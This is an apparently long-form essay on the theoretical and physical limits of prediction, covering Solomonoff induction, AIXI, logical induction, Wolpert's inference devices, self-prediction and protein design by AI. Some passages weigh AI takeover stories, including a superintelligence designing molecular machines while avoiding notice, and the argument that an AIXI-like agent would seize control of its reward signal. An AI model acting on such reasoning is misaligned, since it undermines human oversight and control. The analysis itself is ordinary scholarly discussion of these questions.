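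| Computer at Lloyd's limit | Total operations | Most decisions it could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg for one second | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 168 |
| 1 kg for the age of the universe | 2 × 10⁶⁸ | 227 |
| The mass of the Earth for the age of the universe | 1 × 10⁹³ | 309 |

Extra hardware hardly helps when a problem has to be solved by checking every case. A computer made from the whole Earth could handle only 82 more decisions than a one-kilogram computer could in the same time. A more intelligent system might find a method that avoids checking them all, as good chess programs avoid searching most lines of play, but only if such a method exists.

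### Predicting less detail

An agent rarely needs to know everything about a system. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld made this point in response to Wolfram in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They tested it more fully in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, where they tried to coarse-grain all 256 rules of the simple type that includes Rules 30 and 110.

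For each rule, they grouped the cells into blocks of equal size and replaced each block with a single cell. They then looked for a second rule that described exactly how these larger cells changed, for every possible starting row. If the blocks were three cells wide, for example, running the original rule for three steps and then replacing the blocks had to give the same row as replacing the blocks first and then running the new rule for one step.

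Israeli and Goldenfeld succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules, including some with very complicated behaviour. Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random. They divided the pattern into blocks of three cells and coloured a block black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then followed Rule 128, in which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier. Under this rule, black regions shrink from the edges at a constant speed.

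The coarse description omits all detail smaller than three cells. A small change inside a block that isn't fully black can spread through Rule 146 without limit, but the coarse description stays the same. Rule 128 is useful for predicting how long a large black region will last, but it gives almost no information about the colour of a particular cell.

A coarse description of Rule 184, a simple model of traffic, loses less of what matters. In this model, a black cell is a car, a white cell is empty road, and a car moves forward whenever the cell ahead of it is empty. With blocks of two cells, the coarse description records only whether each block holds zero, one or two cars. It omits the exact position of each car but still shows the traffic jams.

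One of Israeli and Goldenfeld's simplified descriptions of Rule 110 keeps almost no information. They found a five-cell pattern that the rule can never produce, although it can be present at the start. They coloured blocks with this pattern black and all others white, so the coarse row turns white after one step and stays white. This prediction is always right, but it conveys only that the pattern never appears after the start. Other descriptions kept much more information and so saved little work, such as one that merged only two of the 64 possible six-cell blocks.

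The researchers had a more interesting result with a 14-colour automaton that can also imitate any other automaton. It has a coarse four-colour version in which nothing ever changes, and which correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores the rest. But the original design left part of the automaton's rule unspecified, and the researchers filled the gaps in a way that made this simplification possible.

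The 16 rules they could not simplify were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. They suspected they had run out of computing power, because they could check every two-colour summary only for blocks of up to four cells. They also argued that simple descriptions become more common at larger scales. A rule for large blocks has an enormous table of possible cases, but the whole table follows from the short original rule, so it contains many regularities. Their computer experiments supported this idea but did not prove it.

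Even Rule 30 has some predictable features. In Wolfram's count of the first billion cells in the centre column, 50.0025 percent were black. A forecaster can predict the proportion of black cells very accurately without being able to predict the colour of the next cell. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram accepts that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", and thinks brains and science work by finding them.

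But an agent cannot freely choose these pockets of reducibility. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that each cellular automaton allows only certain simplified descriptions. Whether irreducibility obstructs a plan therefore depends on whether one of these descriptions preserves the quantity the plan needs.

### Designing molecules by computation

In some stories about AI takeover, a superintelligence designs molecular machines entirely by computation and has a laboratory make them, and they work the first time. Critics object that the necessary calculations would take far too long. Chemistry is a good test of this objection because physicists have known its main equation since 1926 and still cannot solve it exactly for most molecules.

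Electrons affect one another, so an exact description has to cover every combination of their positions. Suppose a programmer represents space as a grid with 10 points in each direction, or 1,000 points in all. Describing one electron takes 1,000 numbers, describing two takes a million, and describing N takes 10³ᴺ. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them and would need 10⁸⁴ numbers. Even at one bit per number, Lloyd's kilogram computer could store a description of at most ten electrons.

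A quantum computer could hold the same description in about 280 quantum bits, because ten quantum bits can distinguish 1,000 positions. It might still have difficulty finding the state the electrons would settle into.

Chemists usually avoid the exact description. A popular method, density functional theory, tracks the average density of electrons at each point, which takes only 1,000 numbers on the same grid however many electrons there are. But chemists then have to approximate how the electrons interact. With a simple approximation, simulating ten times as many electrons takes about 1,000 times as much computation. The calculated band gap of a material, which is the range of energies its electrons cannot have, can be wrong by a factor of two. A much more accurate method, GW, takes about 10,000 times as much computation for ten times as many electrons, and its band gaps for some simple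 materials are still off by around 10 percent.

Critics of the takeover stories conclude that a superintelligence would also have to approximate, make mistakes and run experiments. The weak point in their argument is that the difficulty of computing one property of any given material is little evidence about other tasks. An attacker who cannot break a cipher mathematically can sometimes work out the key from how long a device takes to use it. A molecular designer can choose molecules whose behaviour is easy to predict.

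AI systems have also learned shortcuts from data. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the folded shapes of many proteins accurately without simulating how they fold. By November 2026, general-purpose models could design proteins too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes models that do this by reasoning and writing code, and reports laboratory evidence of binding to five targets.

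The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reported in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to the five targets. Specialized biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. The laboratory tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9 percent) bound their target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized protein-design model, had reported 19 percent in separate experiments.

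This success rate is remarkable for such a large search. A protein 60 amino acids long has 20⁶⁰, or about 10⁷⁸, possible sequences. Lloyd's kilogram computer could not list them all in the age of the universe. The models must have been using regularities in how proteins behave, which is what a pocket of reducibility would look like in practice.

Success also varied widely between targets. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, lists 18 successful designs for one target but only 8, 5, 3 and 1 for the others. The models did better in a second experiment, which started from working antibodies. They redesigned parts of these antibodies, and about two thirds of the new versions bound their targets.

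Binding is only an early step towards a useful drug, let alone a molecular machine. According to oaoage, researchers would still have to test whether the proteins are stable and safe, have the intended biological effect, and also bind to the wrong targets. Simulations are a poor substitute for such tests. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, OpenAI's account of an earlier project, notes that computer-only evaluations of protein models are often of limited value, because better scores may not make a protein more useful in practice.

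The results weaken the claim that designing molecules is computationally hopeless, but protein designs are still far from reliable on the first try. Suppose a machine needs five new proteins, and each design has an independent 10.9 percent chance of working. If the designer makes one version of each, the chance that all five work is about 1 in 65,000. Making and testing 20 versions of each raises the chance of finding at least one working version of every protein to about 59 percent. That requires 100 laboratory tests, each of which takes time and gives other people a chance to notice.

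## Why the ideal predictor cannot be computed

A forecaster who knows the laws of a system may still struggle to measure its state or calculate what it will do. Most agents also have to learn the laws, by working out which of many possible worlds is producing their observations. There is a precise mathematical account of how to do this, but no computer can carry it out.

### Solomonoff induction

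In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed treating every computer program as a hypothesis about the world. Suppose the observations are a string of bits. His method, now known as Solomonoff induction, has four steps:

1. List every program that could run on some fixed general-purpose computer.
2. Give a program that is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so that each extra bit halves the weight.
3. Discard every program whose output disagrees with the bits seen so far.
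4. Predict the next bit by comparing the total weight of the remaining programs that print 1 next with the total weight of those that print 0.

If x is the string so far, the total weight of the programs that agree with it is

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then ξ(x1) / ξ(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

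Suppose the string is 01010101 and only two programs agree with it. One is 10 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 15 bits long and prints 01 four times, then only 1s. The shorter program has 32 times the weight of the longer one, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 32/33, or about 97 percent. If the next bit is 1, the predictor discards the shorter program.

This method learns quickly. Suppose a program of K bits generates the sequence. Whenever the predictor gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, the surviving programs lose at least half their total weight. That total starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^(−K), the weight of the true program. The predictor can therefore make at most K such mistakes, even if the sequence goes on forever. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) derives a similar bound on the predictor's total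 squared error. He also describes Solomonoff's result that, in worlds that involve chance, the predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones as long as a computer could calculate the true ones.

### AIXI

Hutter's agent AIXI uses the same weights to choose actions. In each cycle the agent takes an action a and receives a percept x, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r. A hypothesis is now a program q that takes in the agent's actions and puts out percepts. In cycle k, with m as the last cycle it plans for, AIXI picks

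aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × ξ(x₁…xₘ | a₁…aₘ)

Here ξ(x₁…xₘ | a₁…aₘ) is the total weight of all programs that output percepts x₁ to xₘ when given actions a₁ to aₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. For each possible future, it multiplies the sum of the rewards by the weight of the programs that agree with both that future and the actual past. Each Σ sums the results over the percepts the agent might receive, which it does not control. Each max represents the agent choosing its best action at that point. AIXI then takes the first action of the best plan, sees what happens, and repeats the calculation.

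AIXI maximizes expected utility, with total reward as the utility and Solomonoff's weights as the probabilities. With two possible actions and four possible percepts per cycle, planning 50 cycles ahead means searching about 10⁴⁵ branches. A fast enough computer could search them all because the number is finite, but no computer can calculate the weights exactly.

### Why no computer can find the weights

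Calculating ξ(x) requires knowing which programs will eventually print x. A program might print the first half of x and then run for a year without printing anything. It might eventually print the rest or never print another bit, and by Turing's theorem no algorithm can tell which in every case.

One can estimate ξ(x) by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one that finishes printing x. This estimate only rises towards the true value. But a prediction is a ratio of two such sums, so its estimate can rise or fall. In the example above, the 15-bit program might finish first, making it look certain that the next bit is 1. When the 10-bit program finishes, the estimated probability of a 1 drops to 3 percent, and an even shorter and slower program could reverse the forecast again.

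*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls quantities like this "limit computable". A program can produce estimates that converge to the right answer, but nobody can tell from the estimates when they are close enough.

Leike and Hutter show that AIXI, as usually defined, is not even limit computable. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value. No amount of computing may be enough to establish that they are tied, and the estimate of which is better could keep changing. Leike and Hutter avoid this problem by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best. With a change to how AIXI's value is defined over an infinite future, this version is limit computable.

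### The sequence that defeats a predictor

No computer program can make predictions as good as Solomonoff's, even if it avoids calculating all the weights. In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no method can both run on a computer and eventually detect every pattern that a computer could generate. His argument was part of a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to write down a logic of scientific inference.

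Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short version of the proof. Take any computable predictor, ask for its forecast, and make the next bit the opposite. Then repeat. For example, suppose the predictor always forecasts whichever bit has been more common so far, and forecasts 0 when there is a tie:

| Bits so far | Forecast | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
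| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 | 1 |

The predictor is wrong every time, although the sequence 10101… has an obvious pattern. A better predictor would learn that pattern, but the same procedure would then produce a different sequence that it gets wrong. The procedure only runs the predictor and flips its answer, so if the predictor is computable, the sequence is too. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem only because it is uncomputable, so no program can generate the sequence that would defeat it.

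Forecasting probabilities does not help. If the predictor gives a 70 percent chance of a 1, the procedure makes the next bit 0. The statistician Philip Dawid pointed out that every statistical forecasting system is badly calibrated on some sequences. Choosing forecasts at random does not help either, because the procedure can estimate the odds of each forecast and produce the bit that the predictor is less likely to forecast.

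Sterkenburg adds that stronger machines would face the same problem. A predictor with access to a device that could solve Turing's halting problem would fail on some sequence generated with the same device.

The sequence that defeats a predictor comes from a program that runs a copy of that predictor at every step. Ordinary processes such as storms and the motion of planets don't do this, so the argument does not show that they are hard to predict. The proof more closely matches situations in which someone else can run the agent's program and respond to the result.

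### Powerful predictors cannot be simple

Solomonoff's theory is short and elegant, but Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no computable theory is both nearly as general and nearly as simple. He measured the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and counted a predictor as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

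A diagonal argument shows that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be at least roughly that complex itself. The program that defeats a predictor consists of the predictor plus a few instructions for flipping its output, so it is longer than the predictor by only a constant number of bits, c. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence that defeats it must be more complex than n, so the predictor's own complexity must be greater than n − c. For example, to learn every sequence that a million-bit program could generate, a predictor must be about a million bits long, even with unlimited time and data.

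A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, if a sequence consists of a million random bits followed by endless 0s, a predictor that always forecasts 0 will be right about every bit after the first million. But no simple predictor can learn all sequences up to a high level of complexity.

Legg's next result is more encouraging. One short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, which covers any sequence anybody could generate in practice. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, finds those that agree with the data, and uses the first of these, in a fixed order, to predict the next bit. After 100 bits, this takes up to about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. The one-kilogram computer at Lloyd's physical limit would need nearly 400 years to predict that one bit. Legg notes that his main theorem also holds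 for measures of complexity that count running time, so a fast predictor will fail on some sequence that is about as fast to generate.

Legg also shows that, above some level of complexity, no consistent formal system can prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to that level. If one could, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, then print the predictor named in it. That program would be a short description of the predictor, which contradicts the fact that such a predictor must be complex. Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

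In these results, a predictor's length includes everything it contains before the sequence begins, so a short learning program can become a very complex predictor by storing what it learns from a large body of data. People might therefore have a simple theory of how to train powerful predictors without a simple theory of what the trained predictors do.

### Computable versions and their costs

Hutter proposed a computable variant of AIXI called AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. It searches for proofs that a program never overestimates its own future reward, runs the programs for which it finds one, and takes the action output by the program with the highest estimate. Hutter shows that AIXItl is at least as good, by his measure of intelligence, as any other agent within the same limits on length and time.

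There are about 2^l programs to run, so each cycle takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. Even if t were a single step, a computer made from the whole Earth could not finish one cycle in the age of the universe if l were more than about 309 bits, which is fewer than 40 characters of text.

AIXItl also uses about 2^l times as many steps per cycle as the agents it outperforms, which are limited to t steps. Hutter's earlier paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, says that the best result would be an agent that takes at most t steps and is at least as good as every other agent with that limit, but that such an agent may not exist.

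Practical methods are less general. Legg's examples include the Lempel–Ziv algorithm, which is also used to compress files, and Context Tree Weighting, which combines many models that each predict from a limited number of recent symbols. Both run quickly and learn some complex sequences but not others. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) cites 2011 work by Veness and colleagues as a practical approximation of AIXI.

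Recent theoretical work has mostly changed what the ideal agent predicts. AIQI, an agent described in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), predicts its total reward over a fixed number of steps, rounded to a chosen precision, instead of modelling each percept. The diagonal argument still applies. Legg had already pointed out that a computable agent has to predict its rewards, so his results also apply to such agents.

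Other researchers have put the agent inside the world it models. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses a limit-computable mathematical device to keep predictions consistent among agents that have to predict one another. Limit computability is an improvement on AIXI, but it still provides no way to tell when an estimate is good enough to act on.

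### Logical omniscience

Solomonoff's predictor also knows what every program will print without running it. This is a case of logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Standard probability theory makes the same assumption.

The laws of probability do not allow a reasoner to be uncertain about a mathematical claim just because it hasn't done the calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the claim is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the reasoner must give it a probability of zero.

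This kind of doubt is called logical uncertainty. An agent can resolve its uncertainty about a digit of π just by thinking for longer, whereas it has to look at a coin to learn how it landed. The chess program that knows the rules and the position but not the winner is also logically uncertain.

Some of the standard arguments for rational consistency also assume logical omniscience. In one of them, an agent with inconsistent probabilities counts as irrational because a clever bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker can do this to anyone who is unaware of some logical fact, so every bounded agent is irrational by that standard.

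### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues, then at MIRI, proposed a weaker standard that a computer can meet. They imagine a market with a share for every mathematical statement. A share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75 percent. Each day, a slow deductive process proves more theorems, and traders buy and sell at the current prices. Each trader is a program whose daily running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days passed.

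A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without bound. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, and a trader bought one share every day. After a proof appeared, the trader would gain 50 cents a day at no risk. The market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit it.

The researchers also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it combines a growing list of traders into one, giving each a limited budget, and then searches for prices at which the combined trader can make almost no profit. Such prices always exist because the rules require a trader's orders to change smoothly as prices change. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price for a statement such as "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today" would prevent them from profiting.

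Many good properties follow from this criterion. In the limit, the prices become consistent probabilities, with every theorem at $1. The market also learns patterns before it can check them. Suppose a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. The market will eventually assign a probability near 1 to each new run printing one of these numbers, long before the run finishes. If the distant digits of π are hard to predict, the market will eventually give each possible digit a probability of about 10 percent.

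All these guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that replacing the prices on any finite number of days with arbitrary values would not stop the market from meeting the criterion, so a market that gave every statement a probability of zero for its first billion days could still qualify.

There is also no general way to calculate how long a theorem's price will take to get close to $1. Suppose a formula could give a date by which the price of any theorem would be as close to $1 as desired. The price of a statement that is not a theorem settles below $1. An algorithm could therefore determine whether any given statement is a theorem by checking its price against stricter and stricter thresholds while also searching for a proof. No algorithm can do that for every statement, so no such formula exists.

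The method also has no way to prioritize the questions that matter for a decision. Its inventors called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". But they showed that a computable reasoner can have sensible beliefs about facts it has not worked out, so a theory of rational belief does not have to assume logical omniscience.

### What an uncomputable ideal can show

AIXI can serve as an upper limit. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. By definition, no agent can score higher than AIXI on this measure. Because the score is an average, an agent can still do better than AIXI in any particular environment if it has the right assumptions about it built in, since AIXI has to learn them.

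Researchers disagree about whether AIXI is a useful guide to building real agents. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal must be limit computable to be useful for this, so they looked for a version of AIXI that is. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) takes the same view and offers another limit-computable agent, whose average performance eventually approaches the best possible.

Sterkenburg objects that anyone using such a method has to decide when to stop calculating and make a prediction. If a computer can apply the stopping rule, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and the diagonal argument applies to it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) similarly concludes that no computable approximation behaves like the ideal, even in the long run. This objection seems right about the guarantees. For example, the bound of K mistakes does not carry over to any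 program that could run.

Even the ideal predictor guarantees little over a limited period. Program length, and therefore K, depends on the programming language. If translating from one language to another takes a million-bit program, changing the language could add a million mistakes to the bound. Two perfect Solomonoff predictors that use different languages could make different predictions for longer than any real agent will exist.

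The ideal has still inspired practical ideas. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that it is now common in statistics and machine learning to combine many predictors, reward the accurate ones and penalize complexity. Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for simplicity explains why Solomonoff's method works. The method is reliable because it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, which a real system cannot do. A real system has to make restrictive assumptions, which help it in some environments and mislead it in others.

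Some arguments based on AIXI therefore apply to real machines better than others. The argument that AIXI would try to seize control of its reward signal relies on AIXI choosing actions by expected reward. A computable agent can choose actions the same way, so the argument also applies to it if it can tell that seizing the signal is possible. The claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent could learn to predict any environment relies on AIXI's ideal predictor, which no machine can compute.

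## Agents that try to predict themselves

An agent that is part of the world has to predict a world that contains its own actions. Suppose a computer forecasts which of two buttons a machine will press, and shows the forecast on a screen. The machine reads the screen and presses the other button. Every displayed forecast will be wrong, even though the machine is simple and deterministic.

A forecast of a machine's action can fail when the action depends on the forecast. The diagonal argument uses the same dependence to show that every computable predictor fails on some sequence. A forecast hidden from the machine could still be right, but an agent that forecasts its own action may be unable to hide the forecast from itself, because the same agent does both the predicting and the acting.

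### An old argument about free will

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that even a machine governed by classical physics could not predict all of its own future states. He drew partly on Kurt Gödel's work on mathematical statements that refer to themselves. Donald MacKay, who studied the brain, made a related point about people in 1960. If a scientist works out from the state of your brain that you will choose tea, and you come to believe this, your brain is no longer in the state the scientist measured. MacKay concluded that you would not be wrong to refuse to regard the choice as settled.

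Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that a person who wants to be unpredictable can prove a forecast wrong without hearing it. If the person has the same information and computing power as the predictor, they can work out the forecast and then do something else.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had overlooked the time these calculations take. Suppose the predictor calculates for p steps and the person for a steps. The predictor can follow the person's reasoning to its end only if p is greater than a, and the person can copy the predictor's reasoning and then react to it only if a is greater than p. Either could succeed against an opponent with a fixed amount of time, but the two conditions cannot both hold, so Scriven was wrong to assume that both could have enough time.

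### Wolpert's inference devices

The physicist David Wolpert found a version of the paradox that does not depend on time or computing power. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) gives a short account of it. Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe in which a certain device exists. Wolpert describes the device by two functions of the history u:

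- The setup function, X(u), gives the way someone has configured the device, including the question it has to answer.
- The conclusion function, Y(u), gives the device's answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no.

Both depend on u because the device is part of the universe. Let Γ(u) be the quantity to predict, such as whether the sky is clear or cloudy at noon. The device *weakly infers* Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x such that in every history with X(u) = x,

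Y(u) = 1 if Γ(u) = γ, and Y(u) = −1 otherwise

In the weather example, one setup must always give the right answer to "Will it be cloudy?" and another must always give the right answer to "Will it be clear?"

This definition is generous. Wolpert gives an example with only three possible histories:

| History | Setup X | Conclusion Y | Quantity Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | 1 |
| b | 2 | no | 1 |
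| c | 1 | no | 2 |

Under setup 1, the device correctly answers whether Γ is 1. Setup 2 occurs only in history b, where the device correctly answers "no" to whether Γ is 2. The device therefore counts as inferring Γ, even though its answer under setup 2 is right only by luck. This generous definition makes the impossibility results stronger, because they apply even to devices that are right by luck.

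Wolpert's first theorem is that every device fails to infer something. For the proof, let Γ be the device's own conclusion, Y, and ask whether Y is −1. A correct device would have to satisfy

Y(u) = 1 exactly when Y(u) = −1

No history can satisfy this. In ordinary language, the question is "Will you answer no?", and both possible answers are wrong.

The device can fail even on a question that does not mention it. Suppose the world is deterministic and the device answers at eleven o'clock. Some states of the world at noon can follow only from a "no" at eleven. Whether the world will be in one of those states at noon is a question about the physical future, but the device cannot answer it correctly. Giving Laplace's demon a second demon for the questions that defeat the first, and an overseer to choose between them, would not help, because the whole team counts as one device and the theorem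 applies to it.

The second theorem is that two devices cannot both infer each other's conclusions if they can be configured independently, meaning that any setup of one can occur with any setup of the other. Suppose one device, Bob, is asked "Is Alice answering yes?" and the other, Alice, is asked "Is Bob answering no?" Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so at least one must be wrong. Therefore, in any group of independently configurable devices, at most one can infer all the others.

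Neither theorem relies on chaos, quantum mechanics or limited computing power. Both hold in a universe with finitely many possible histories, and for machines that could solve problems no ordinary computer can. They hold even when the device gives its prediction after the event. *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, an earlier paper by Wolpert, showed that giving the computer the correct answer as part of its input makes no difference.

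### What the theorems leave open

The theorems rule out a guarantee of being right about everything, but they allow high accuracy on most questions. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), Wolpert claimed only that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense".

The second theorem becomes much weaker once some histories are more probable than others. Wolpert measures accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than tossing a coin. He constructs two independently configurable devices that infer each other with accuracy as close to 1 as desired. Some possible combinations of setups still make one device wrong, as the theorem requires, but they almost never occur.

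A stricter limit applies again if the setups are also statistically independent. When each device has two equally likely setups, the product of the two accuracies cannot exceed ¼. Both devices could then have an accuracy of ½, which here means being right 75 percent of the time. For example, each could always answer one of two questions about the other device correctly and guess at the second.

Wolpert also rejects an earlier claim that a prediction about a person's future cannot account for the effect of that person learning it. He points out that control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, does this routinely. Bellman's equation, for example, values an action by assuming that the agent will respond well to whatever it learns later. Some forecasts also remain true after people hear them. The contrarian machine is a special case because it responds to every forecast by making it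 false.

### Why deciding can be faster than predicting

In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), Lloyd asked how quickly an agent could find out its own decision. He considered "deciders", programs that have a time limit T to answer a yes-or-no question. If a decider has not answered by then, its answer counts as no.

Suppose every decider answers within a time limit T, and a program F could forecast any decider's answer to any problem within the same limit. If every decider has a number, we can construct a new decider, G, that receives a number k, runs F to find out how decider k would answer problem k, and gives the opposite answer. If F is fast enough, G also finishes within T, so F should be able to forecast G. But when G receives its own number, it does the opposite of what F forecasts. So no such F exists, and any general method of forecasting decisions must sometimes take longer than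 T. Lloyd notes that time proportional to T² is enough, which could mean about a trillion steps for a decision that takes a million.

The same argument applies to a decider that answers questions about itself. Lloyd concludes that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself". He thinks this explains why people feel their choices are open until they make them.

The proof concerns prediction methods that have to work for every decider. Some deciders can be very easy to predict. Lloyd's wife knew that at a restaurant in Santa Fe he would study the menu for a long time and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as he always did. Lloyd writes that, "on average", predicting other people's decisions takes at least as much computation as making them. His proof does not establish this, because it shows only that some decisions are slow to predict.

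Other physicists doubt that free will depends on how quickly someone can be predicted. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, imagine a computer in a safe that simulates a cook named John to predict his choice of breakfast. They argue that John's freedom cannot depend on whether the computer finishes before or after he eats. They ask instead whether every successful prediction has to reproduce the thoughts that led to his choice. They conjecture that this is true of most processes, but have not proved it. If they are right, predicting such an agent exactly requires running something very like a copy of it.

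### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can also choose badly because it learns its own decision early. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent knows its own program and the rules of the situation. Its program searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". The agent takes the $5 if the program finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10.

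If the agent searches for long enough, it takes the $5, even though one would expect it to take the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose a proof of P exists. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent gets $5.
3. The second half is true as well, because in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
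4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this too.
5. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.
6. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

More thinking does not correct the mistake, and the agent never takes the $10, so it never sees evidence against its belief.

An agent that uses probabilities runs into a similar difficulty. To judge the $10 it needs the probability of each outcome given that it takes the $10, which is

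P(outcome and takes $10) / P(takes $10)

If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, this is 0/0, which has no value.

Adding uncertainty about its own action does not necessarily help the agent. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is almost certain that it will take the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and a damaged agent would probably also do harmful things. The agent therefore expects going right to end badly and goes left, even if going right would be better.

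A more promising remedy is to make the agent take each action occasionally, at times it cannot predict. If it faces similar choices often enough, it learns what each action leads to. But an action taken as a rare exception can have different results from the same action taken as a policy. For example, a security guard who steals once at random might escape punishment, but nobody would hire a guard whose known policy is to steal.

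Another safeguard uses the contrarian machine. According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), an agent can avoid these misleading proofs only if it is willing to defy a proof that it will take a certain action. If the agent would take the $10 if it found a proof that it takes the $5, then a sound system of logic contains no such proof.

Demski and Garrabrant think the problem shows that nobody has a good theory of what an agent inside the world is doing when it considers an action it will not take. They do not expect future machines to have trouble choosing between banknotes, and people make the choice easily.

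### Whether deliberation excludes prediction

Some philosophers would say that the agent's mistake was to predict its choice while it was still choosing. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that a deliberating agent should not assign probabilities to its own options. One of their arguments is about betting. The price someone will pay for a bet on rain indicates how likely they think rain is. But if you are choosing between tea and coffee and someone offers you $100 for picking tea, the bet gives you a reason to pick tea, so your willingness to take it is weak evidence of how likely you were to pick tea before the offer. They also argued that such probabilities would be useless, since you can compare tea with coffee without knowing how likely you are to pick either.

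Levi added that an agent can choose only among options it regards as possible. If it is certain that it will choose rationally, it has ruled out every irrational option, so advice about which option to choose cannot rule out any more.

Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in 2002 that the betting argument shows a problem with using bets to measure probabilities. You could still think you will probably pick tea when nobody has offered you a bet. James Joyce also defended such beliefs that year, pointing out that they can help make themselves true. If believing that you will go for a run helps get you out of the door, the belief can be reasonable even without independent evidence. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) also rejects the link between probabilities and bets.

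How likely an agent thinks it is to take an action can also affect its decision. In a story by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Death waits for a man in either Damascus or Aleppo, depending on a reliable prediction of where the man will go. The more likely the man thinks he is to go to Aleppo, the more reason he has to choose Damascus.

The critics seem right that an agent can predict its own choice while making it. People often know which job offer they will accept before they finish thinking it over. But the five-and-ten problem supports a narrower version of Spohn's view, because the agent goes wrong by using the fact that it will take the $5 to judge what the $10 is worth.

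### Planning by self-prediction

An agent can safely use predictions of its later choices to make its present one. *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, a 2023 paper by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a theoretical agent that does this, called Self-AIXI, as an alternative to AIXI. AIXI plans by searching through everything it could do at every future step, whereas Self-AIXI predicts what it will do later and uses that prediction to evaluate its current options.

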